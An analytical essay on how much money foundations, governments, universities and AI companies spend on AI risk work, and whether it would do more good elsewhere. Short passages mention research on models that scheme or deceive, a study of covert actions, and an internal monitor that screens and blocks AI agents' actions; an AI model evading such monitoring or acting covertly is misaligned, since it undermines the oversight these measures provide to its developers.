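A long list of donors can also hide an organization's dependence on one of them. FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. But a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2025 probably made up most of the total.

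The growth of other foundations should help as long as their donors want different things, and to some extent they do. Tallinn wants to fund restrictions on AI, such as speed limits on its development, certificates for data centres, and off-switches. He also wants to support AI tools that set a good example. The OpenAI Foundation puts more weight on protecting society from misuse.

The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest, however, because its wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares. If it funded research that persuaded governments to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, it could lose far more on the shares than it spent on the research. It may fund such research anyway, and Zaremba says independent institutions should evaluate models. An essay in The Counterfactual, a newsletter that supports AI safety work, still concludes that the field can't rely on the foundations of AI companies.

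People also move between these institutions. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to run the OpenAI Foundation's work on disease. Christiano, who received a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. A foundation that avoided everyone with AI safety experience would probably choose worse grants. But people who know each other and have read the same arguments for years are likely to overlook the same mistakes, so another foundation run by them corrects fewer errors than one would expect from its budget.

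Bouchard proposes a study by academics who start from scratch. It would be a good test of whether this matters, and a foundation could commission it for much less than 1% of its budget. None of the 14 grants in the sample funds such a study, though Epoch's measurements would be useful to whoever did it.

### Peer review

Bouchard and other critics complain that much of the field's work, including published papers and the proposals that foundations fund, never goes through peer review.

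The criticism about papers is only partly fair. Of the foundation's 20 newest grants when Bouchard was arguing about them, seven went to academic research at universities, where researchers normally submit their work to journals or conferences. Independent organisations often publish only on their own websites. Readers criticise that work in public, sometimes very well, but nobody is assigned to check it.

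Peer review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2014 the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A funder who relied entirely on such committees would often be choosing at random among decent proposals.

The complaint is stronger when applied to proposals. A government science agency usually asks several outside specialists to assess a proposal of a few hundred thousand dollars. Some AI safety programmes do the same. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals at Britain's AI Security Institute. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs only two people to assess it. Its staff, who think time is short, can reply that months of review would do more harm than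 a few mistakes. That is a reasonable answer for a $50,000 grant, but for $160 million, four outside critics could spend a month on the plan for perhaps a thousandth of the money while Resolution started hiring.

### How much money the field can absorb

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the best-known warning about too much money. He was writing about governments, though people sometimes cite the warning against foundations. Asked what would happen if alignment research received $100 billion a year, he replied that if a government spent that much, people with useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would then set its standards, because in his view a field's average researchers, rather than its best ones, decide which work succeeds. He would rather have no funding at all than public funding.

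He illustrated the danger with a folk tale. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who shows him the tree where his gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree and goes home for a shovel. When he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. A flooded field might still contain good research, but newcomers and funders wouldn't be able to find it.

Wentworth compared this with cancer research, where he thinks a large influx of money lowered the average quality of the work. Clinical trials still show which cancer drugs work, but alignment has no equivalent test. Critics pointed out that machine learning is a huge field with plenty of public money and still makes progress, and that interpretability and other experimental work get quick feedback. Wentworth answered that the dangers most likely to kill people give no such feedback, so a field guided by feedback will ignore them.

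Wentworth trusted private funders more because they understood the problem well enough to pick out useful work. One of his opponents, who had talked to funders, said that most judge by superficial signs and rarely study the technical details. Growth makes this worse unless the number of competent grantmakers grows too. The Counterfactual puts the number of grantmakers in the field at 30 to 60, and reports that three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical team moved $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each.

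Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whom the essay quotes, says his team tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants in a year. He thinks the impact per dollar "has stayed about the same". If so, the field hasn't reached its limit. But the people who chose the grants made that judgement, and they did so before most of the 2026 money went out. Most of the foundation's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

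Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, whereas applicants normally ask for too much and the funder cuts the budget. It gave Epoch $68 million over three years, more than twice its support over the previous four, so Epoch will receive more than 2.6 times as much per year from the foundation. Few directors would refuse such an offer, even if they doubted they could hire enough good people. The foundation says it still rejects many proposals, including good ones, and doesn't think every organisation should grow.

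An essay in The Counterfactual calls for far more AI safety funding but agrees that research alone can't absorb billions, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It suggests spending billions on mass media and political campaigns instead, since those industries can already absorb such sums. That would avoid the shortage of researchers, but money can be wasted on media and campaigns too. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that the essay calls the field's biggest media project, sold about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas and earned $713,480.

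### Whether anyone checks old grants

Foundations could settle part of this dispute by publishing how their old grants turned out, but they rarely do. Two of the most informative examples are Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI and its 2017 follow-up on the Future of Life Institute's competition. Both concern sums that Open Philanthropy now commits in a few days.

Outsiders have occasionally tried to assess how grants turned out. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants mainly to individuals, had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half had done as well as expected or better and about a quarter had done worse than hoped or failed. He found too little information to judge the rest. The grants were small and only one person rated them, so the proportions may not hold for anything larger. The fund hasn't published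 a payout report for a long time.

Coefficient Giving's account of its growth reports how many dollars it approved and how quickly. The foundation acknowledges that dollars are only a proxy for progress, but it doesn't say which earlier grants failed or what share of them did. This may be because many effects take years to appear, but the foundation could still write down now what it expects Resolution to achieve by 2028. Resolution says it will either make progress towards more reliable alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard. Both would be useful, but without a forecast it will be difficult to tell the second result from a failure.

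## What governments, universities and AI companies spend

Spending by governments, universities and AI companies is harder to estimate than spending by foundations, which publish most of their grants. Governments publish the budgets of their AI institutes but rarely divide them by topic, few universities track what they spend on AI safety, and AI companies mostly don't disclose their figures.

### Public budgets

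Britain publishes the clearest figures. Its AI Security Institute was due to receive £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which runs the institute. The department says in a footnote that the money is to "maintain current operations". The budget falls by 9% and then stays flat. At 2% annual inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. These are plans, and the department says it may move money between years and programmes.

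Coefficient Giving expects to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the British government's institute has slightly less to spend.

The safety institute's share of DSIT's £13.9 billion research and development budget for 2025/26 was just under 0.5%. The department gave about twice as much to the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards of measurement. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has set aside £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is nearly seven times what the safety institute will get over the same period.

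The institute spends most of its money on work concerning AI systems that already exist, such as the simulated attacks it ran with GPT-6 Astra. It studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It also pays outside researchers through its £5 million Challenge Fund, which can support at least 25 projects at up to £200,000 each. The fund covers problems such as AI misuse and failures in critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The critics' second premise isn't an argument against this work, though it might be one against some of the alignment research the institute supports. The published budget doesn't list spending on that research separately.

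A critic could also object that the institute is funded as part of a plan to promote AI. Its £240 million for 2026 to 2030 comes from a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the government is also paying for a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research. One purpose of the Challenge Fund is to increase public confidence in AI so that more of the economy adopts it. That is sensible if the tests are good, but if they miss something important, people will rely on systems they should distrust, which is roughly what Cappelen and colleagues predict in their argument about the climber.

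Other governments have promised less. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. It tests models for abilities such as hacking, and in 2025 it published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, as part of a C$2.4 billion package that went mainly to computing power and the AI industry.

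The European Union's AI Office is mainly a regulator that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Some of its staff work on promoting AI, so its whole budget would overstate its spending on safety. A better indication is the contract for about €9 million that it advertised in 2025 for technical help in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The US National Science Foundation's programme for safe machine learning was worth $20 million, including the foundation money mentioned earlier.

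These sums come from different years and cover different periods. Averaged over the years they cover and added to the British budget, they come to somewhat over $100 million a year, or about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The total leaves out several countries, including China, Japan and Singapore, as well as ordinary research grants that happen to pay for safety work. But cutting speculative research on superintelligence would save little public money, because the total is small and most of the identifiable money goes to testing and regulating existing models.

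### How many papers are about safety

Nobody has a reliable total for what universities spend on AI safety, so people usually count papers instead. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 2% of all AI research. It used a broad definition of safety and covered journals as well as conferences.

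A newer count covers only leading conferences, where much of the best-regarded AI research appears. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and their share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023, with safety papers increasing from 160 that year to 580 in 2024.

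Silva used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract. The first model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. It classed borderline papers as ethics or safety. A second model, given more detailed instructions, then checked the abstracts of the ethics and safety papers and dropped any paper in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. It confirmed 2,182 of the 3,172 papers that the first model had labelled as safety.

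To check the labels, Silva ran a model from another company on samples of the same papers. The two agreed on 98% of the first decisions and 85% of the second. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because two models that each confirm most papers will often agree by luck. A standard correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

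The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for the second decision, where chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of the papers. Silva also reports a statistic that is less affected when most papers get the same label, and it was 0.79. The exact number of safety papers is therefore uncertain, but labeling mistakes can't explain a 38-fold rise. The rise also appears in the first model's looser count.

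The size of the field depends heavily on how it is defined, so someone can make it look large or small by choosing a definition. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and leaves out general work on making narrow models more reliable. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller used a much broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers that they labelled as safety and that also appear in Silva's collection, Silva's first model classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

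### What the papers study

Very little of the AI safety research these conferences publish is the abstract speculation about imaginary machines that critics often picture, though some research in the field is. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) account for 72% of the safety papers. Nearly 94% of the safety papers use automated measurements, and 38% examine the inside of a model.

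Abstract theory about intelligent agents fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of theory papers barely changed, from six out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282, so the share fell because other safety research grew. Silva warns that shares from years with fewer than 50 safety papers are unstable. In 2020, two more or fewer theory papers would have moved the share by about six percentage points.

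MIRI published much of its theory on its own website or kept it secret, so conference papers were never a good measure of how much theory existed. They better reflect what other researchers have taken up, and few have taken up the theory. Critics who object mainly to work like MIRI's are criticizing a tiny part of the current literature.

Critics can also use the same count to make a different argument. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, are about any of four topics closely tied to catastrophe: tests for dangerous abilities, biological risk, models that scheme or deceive, and "control", which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe might reasonably ask why so few of the field's peer-reviewed papers address one directly.

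The count is low partly because it leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research published their study of covert actions outside a conference. The count also gives each paper only one main topic, so an interpretability paper that might help to detect deception counts as interpretability. Many papers might help in this way, but most of them don't test whether they do.

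Silva and Oduro asked whose safety the field protects. Only 11% of the safety papers' abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers' abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This result is partly due to the classification, which counts most work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds measures that don't depend on that classification. One of them looks at how abstracts describe racial harm, and only 3 of 254 papers about race used the language of safety.

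People who study present harms sometimes accuse AI safety research of crowding out their work. The publication figures only weakly support that charge. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. At the technical conferences alone, their share fell to 4.2%, while safety reached 6.4%. Nobody can tell from these counts how many ethics papers there would have been if safety research had stayed small.

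None of this shows how much universities spend. The count doesn't separate university authors from company authors, who also publish at these conferences, and papers vary widely in cost. A theorist may need only a salary, while an experiment on a large model can use a lot of computing power. Even if safety makes up 6.4% of papers, its share of spending could be much higher or lower.

### Why company accounts don't show safety spending

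Anthropic describes itself as a safety-focused company and has written at length for investors about the dangers of AI. But the draft prospectus for its share sale didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The prospectus said that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

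The omission needn't be evasive, because company accounts usually sort costs by what the company bought, such as chips and salaries, and a company can use the same chips to train a model and later test it for deception. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's registration statement describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic plans its use as a whole, without separate accounts for each kind of work.

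Safety spending is hard even to define, because work such as training on human preferences improves both safety and the product. An accountant could defend assigning all of its cost to safety, or none of it.

Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it classified work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. The estimates also leave out much of what people contribute. Anthropic cautions that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

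Turning the 6% into dollars takes some guesswork. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If half of that went to research, and the July week was typical, then safety computing cost about $270 million in six months. The figure would be $537 million if all of it went to research, which is impossible because Anthropic also has to serve customers. So a single company may spend several hundred million dollars a year on computing power for safety, not counting its safety researchers' pay. That is comparable to what the largest foundation commits.

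That estimate is based on one week and on what Gan describes as best-effort labels. Anthropic chose the week, the labels and the rule for mixed cases. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measurements, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Until they do, or until other companies publish figures using the same method, nobody can say whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

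AI companies could keep better records of how they use computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job run on its chips, with the hours used and the type of chip, then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. In their hypothetical example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power in normal times and 20% after an agreed slowdown. They think companies could too easily cheat with simple logs, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. An audit with that error could still detect a fall from 66% to 20%. But if the error means six percentage points of the total, it would be larger than the share a company like Anthropic devotes to safety, so the audit might not show whether safety research had grown.

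### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over four years. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would do the work.

The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the company was about to acquire far more. If it reserved a fifth of its 2023 chips for the team and its total computing power then doubled every year, the team would have 2.5% of the total after three years, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

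In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of its computing power and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike both left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Before the breakup, the team had run the experiment in which a weak model trained GPT-4.

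OpenAI could still argue that it will have used the promised amount of computing power, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and safety researchers elsewhere in the company also use its chips. But it never published an account of what counted towards the 20%, so its critics and defenders can't check. A funder who makes grants on the assumption that companies will pay for safety research themselves should give such promises little weight unless the company also publishes measurements of the computing power it has used.

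### Safety costs after the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 gave the companies a commercial reason to take more care, and some of the resulting costs would not appear in a safety budget. OpenAI gave up the revenue it would have earned from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, as The Indian Express reports. These decisions may have cost more than a year's grants to independent researchers. But such delays don't necessarily move staff or chips to safety research, because a company that postpones a training run can use the chips to serve customers instead.

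Running safeguards also costs money. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, and an automatic monitor screened each action before an agent carried it out. Soni reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to over 20,000. Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless. According to Business Today, another system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

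Some researchers want companies to spend much more. Gan mentions a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires internal controls and independent auditors, but does not specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

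### Where more computing power would come from

An AI company that gives more chips to safety research has fewer for serving customers or for capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which of those two should be cut. In his model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from automating its programmers' work to building AI that outperforms the top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way.

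Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Extra computing power speeds this up, but with falling returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The speed of learning is set to 1 at the starting safety share of 5%. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company also learns from watching the models it already uses. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

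Taking chips from capability research, unlike taking them from customers, slows progress. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models and delays the benefits of better ones. In the baseline case, taking chips from customers sacrifices less, provided customers can use the chips that capability research frees up once it is finished. Capability research becomes the better source if it uses more than about 64% of the computing power. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra chips should come from capability research. That 73% also includes safety research and internal use, so the conclusion is less clear-cut than a comparison of the two percentages suggests.

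In the model's baseline, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, the company uses most of the extra safety computing early, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. This isn't evidence that the return would really be so extraordinary, because the result depends on assumed inputs. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. He calls the results a conditional scenario, not estimates.

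His tests with other assumptions are more useful for judging whether the money is wasted. With a constant safety share of 14.5%, the risk falls from 75% to 58% in the baseline. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the risk at full speed is 97.9%, and the same increase in computing power lowers it to 96.8%. If half of the protection from early findings disappears by the time the most capable models arrive, the risk still falls substantially, from 87% to 77%.

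Tripling the safety share could be an excellent use of chips or nearly pointless, depending on how much researchers learn with them. A company that already believes in its safety research can use Gan's model to decide where to find the resources. Someone who accepts the critics' third premise would set the productivity of that research close to zero and find almost no benefit from any share.

### The money beside AI investment

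Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a tally Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to exceed that year is about 0.14% of that total.

The two sums aren't quite comparable, because the foundation's figure counts promised grants, while the companies' figure is mostly for buildings and equipment, some of which has little to do with AI. Even if governments, universities, companies and the other foundations together spent five times as much on AI risk work as Coefficient Giving, total spending on that work would still be under 1% of the four companies' investment.

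Grants for AI risk research take little money away from AI development. They are so small compared with AI investment that redirecting all of them to the industry would add almost nothing to it. The effect could be larger inside a single company, where safety researchers compete with other teams for chips and staff.

The ratio can't show that the money is well spent. Someone who buys a $725,000 house and a $1,000 burglar alarm has spent the same proportion on protection, but if the alarm doesn't work, the $1,000 is wasted however much the house cost. The price of the house is also no reason to buy a second alarm without some evidence that the alarms work.

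## Whether the money would have done more good elsewhere

Critics who hold the fourth premise argue that money spent on AI risk work would otherwise have done something useful. If it would have done more good elsewhere, even successful research was a poor use of it. Evans made this argument in 2015 without naming the more deserving causes. Testing it for any one grant requires knowing what the money would otherwise have paid for. Donors rarely reveal this, and they may not know it themselves.

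Proving that AI risk research is useful or useless doesn't settle whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. If a billionaire pays for a worthless proof about idealised agents with money he would otherwise have spent on his yacht, hardly anyone is worse off, so a critic who proves that the research is useless still has to show that the money would have done some good. A defender who proves that it's useful still has to answer the charge of diversion, because a foundation could have taken the money from a vaccination programme to pay for a test that finds a minor fault in a chatbot.

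### An invented $100 million

Imagine that foundations give $100 million to AI risk work in one year, and that we somehow learn what would have happened otherwise. $60 million would have stayed invested, $25 million would have gone to other AI work, such as studies of bias, and $15 million would have gone to global health. If global health charities save one life for every $5,000, then

lives lost to global health = $15 million ÷ $5,000 = 3,000

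A critic who divided the whole $100 million by $5,000 would get 20,000, nearly seven times too many.

The $5,000 is GiveWell's estimate of what its top charities spend to prevent one death, as Berger and Oehlsen reported in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years* (2023). It still looks about right for good programmes. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes a $3 million grant in Somalia that GiveWell expects to avert more than 550 deaths, or under $5,500 each. But the foundation believes, based on GiveWell's estimates, that the $1 billion or more it had given over the years saved over 100,000 lives. That is roughly $10,000 each, which is higher partly because some of the money went to things like preventing anaemia.

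An extra dollar may also buy less than it used to. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the minimum good per dollar it requires of programmes from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The benchmark is based on giving cash to very poor people. Most of GiveWell's programmes do much better than the new minimum, but the weakest it will now fund do three quarters as much good per dollar as the weakest it would fund before.

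The result depends even more on the share that would have gone to global health than on the cost of saving a life:

| Share of the $100 million that would have gone to global health | Lives lost at $5,000 each | Lives lost at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| All | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Tuna and Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donors, plan to give away nearly everything they own within their lifetimes, so they would have given away the $60 million that stayed invested later. If a third of it would eventually have reached global health, the loss grows by up to 4,000 lives. The loss would not grow if the owners would have left the money to their children instead.

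A defender of the research can use the same figures. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 2.7 million would save 3,000 lives on average. If the $100 million lowers the risk by more than that, it does more good than the global health work it displaced, even if future generations count for nothing. A reduction of that size seems easy to achieve but is too small to measure, so defenders and critics can always disagree about whether the research achieved it.

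### The criticism in Vox

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attacked this kind of reasoning in August 2015, after a conference of effective altruists at Google's headquarters. His article was titled "I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity. I came away … worried." Matthews admired the movement's work on global poverty but complained that its members were turning from it to computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. Like Evans, he objected to arguments that rest on a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of future people. He added that such arguments can justify almost anything, because nobody can tell an extremely small probability from one that is far smaller.

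Matthews also feared for poverty work, but spending over the next ten years didn't justify that fear, at least at the movement's largest foundation. The foundation gave more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, an undated page from before the foundation changed its name, put its grants in that field at over $450 million. That is still a large loss to poor people if the money would otherwise have gone to them.

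In 2025 Matthews went to work for the same foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He joined its fund for economic growth and abundance, so the move doesn't show that he changed his mind about AI.

### GiveWell's share

Coefficient Giving began as a project of GiveWell and has published its support for GiveWell's recommendations year by year, so it is the best place to check whether AI risk research has diverted money from other causes.

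| Year | For GiveWell's recommendations | For AI risk work |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $300 million | $64 million |
| 2022 | $350 million | No comparable total |
| 2023 | $100 million | No comparable total |
| 2024 | $100 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $100 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion (originally $175 million) | Over $1 billion expected |

The entries for 2023 to 2025 are one $300 million commitment divided evenly over three years. The AI figure for 2021 is the total Metaculus used to resolve *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021). It covers a single programme, whereas the later figures also include security and field-building, so it isn't strictly comparable with them.

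Funding for malaria nets fell for a mix of reasons, although someone who looked only at the years up to 2025 would conclude that the money had moved to AI.

In late 2021 the foundation tentatively planned to give GiveWell $500 million in each of the next two years (Berger (2021), *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*). It then cut the 2022 figure to $350 million because the stock market fell and its assets shrank by about 40%, not because of AI risk work.

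GiveWell loses more than other grantees when money is short. The foundation ranks possible grants by how much good a dollar would do and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The last grant it can afford sets the bar for all the others. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) gives an example in which one unit is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The first $10 million for a bed-net charity might do 1,100 units of good per dollar, and the next $10 million almost as much, 1,000, because the charity can hand out nets in another district. For a charity that researches malaria treatments, the numbers might be 2,000 and 500, because it soon runs out of specialists to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bed-net charity loses its second $10 million, while the research charity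 loses nothing because its second $10 million was already below the bar.

The same thing happens if the bar rises because the foundation sets aside more money for AI. That was part of the reason it rose in 2023. Berger and Oehlsen gave several reasons for cutting the foundation's GiveWell funding to $100 million a year. One was that the foundation had found more to fund in its work on global catastrophic risks, which covers AI and pandemics, and now planned to spend less on global health than it had expected.

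The collapse of FTX in November 2022 comes close to a natural experiment, because it left good projects on catastrophic risks without money. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) lists this among the reasons a review of the foundation's priorities favoured catastrophic risks over global health for additional money. The loss of one donor to AI risk work therefore cost global health some of its claim on another donor's money. This is the best evidence for the critics, because the foundation describes the choice as one between the two causes.

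Two other facts limit how much of the cut to GiveWell's funding can be blamed on AI. Berger says the foundation's grants for catastrophic risks hadn't increased much by the end of 2023, so it was mostly making room for later spending. The foundation also expected its total for global health and wellbeing to stay at roughly the 2021 level even as GiveWell's share shrank. So, compared with 2021, much of the money GiveWell lost went to the foundation's newer programmes, such as those on air pollution in South Asia and foreign aid policy.

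Other donors didn't make up the difference as quickly as GiveWell had hoped. In April 2023 it expected to raise $421 million from them for 2024, but raised $307 million.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) says the main reason is that the foundation expects much more money from its own donors and others in future. A secondary reason is that the foundation thinks the world may become so rich if transformative AI goes well that poor countries will need far less aid, so money for global health should go out sooner. A forecast that many critics consider fantasy is therefore part of the foundation's case for spending more on global health now. The foundation's largest grant ever is for malaria nets.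 It gave $212 million of a $276 million grant for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, well above the $160 million it gave Resolution.

Both budgets grew in 2026, though they may still be competing. In a letter that March, Berger admitted to "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", and GiveWell might have received even more if the foundation had no interest in AI. But an extra dollar for GiveWell now does less good than it did in 2024. The foundation has lowered its bar for global health grants from about 2,000 units of good per dollar to about 1,000, and in December 2025 it doubted that GiveWell could spend even the $175 million within the year.

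The competition could also return. Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a one-off surge, and the future money that justifies it depends on very volatile assets. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the foundation considers that money as likely to far exceed its expectations as to amount to little or nothing. If little arrives, GiveWell is again the most likely to lose out.

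Some of the money was never available to both causes. Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz supplied about 15% of what the foundation raised or directed in 2024, and many of them chose one cause. Berger (2025) calls their dollars "not fungible" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. If a donor will pay only for work on lead poisoning, that work does not compete with AI laboratories for her money.

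### Public research budgets

Governments seldom say which programme they cut to fund another. Britain did in February 2025, when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. The cut is roughly £6 billion a year, about a hundred times the budget of the AI Security Institute.

When ministers funded the institute, they didn't name any programme that would lose money as a result. The institute is paid for out of the wider AI budget, so if ministers had closed it, they would probably have spent the savings on more computing power for AI researchers. Someone who thinks the institute's tests are worthless could prefer that, but it wouldn't have helped a hospital or a malaria clinic.

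Competition is more direct inside a research agency with a fixed budget. When the US National Science Foundation pays for research on safe machine learning, other computer scientists may have less to apply for, though the amounts are small. The private foundation that shared the cost of that programme reduced the amount the public had to pay. But if the agency would not otherwise have run the programme, the foundation's gift also drew public money towards AI safety, and that money would not appear in a list of the foundation's grants.

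### What skilled researchers would otherwise do

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them, so the larger loss to other fields may be people rather than money. If a good epidemiologist leaves vaccine research to study chatbots, the loss to vaccine research doesn't appear in any budget.

*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, examined how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. It found that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of money. If AI is similar, AI safety grants mostly attract people who already work on machine learning, and few who would otherwise have worked on curing diseases. The finding applies less well to students choosing a first career, whom effective altruists advise, because they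 can switch fields more easily than established scientists can.

The MATS fellowship reports that over 80% of its former fellows now work full-time in AI safety and security. But the programme admits only 4–7% of applicants, and many people that able and interested might have found such jobs without it. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better idea of the programme's effect. Berger mentions in his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager after ten years as a data scientist at Uber, so her move took nothing away from global health.

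Many of the most sought-after people would otherwise work at AI companies. Berger writes that some of the people his foundation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at one. If they would have done similar safety work there, a grant that keeps them outside changes where the work happens more than how much gets done. Others would have worked on making AI more capable. Drawing them away from that work is a gain to people who think advanced AI is dangerous and a loss to people who think it is harmless and useful.

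### Competition with work on present harms

Some critics of AI risk work want the money and attention to go to other problems with AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, helped lead Google's AI ethics research until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In a 2022 essay for WIRED, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", she argued that a few very rich donors were steering the field towards work on an imagined apocalypse. The following year, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted rules that force companies to disclose how they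 build their systems.

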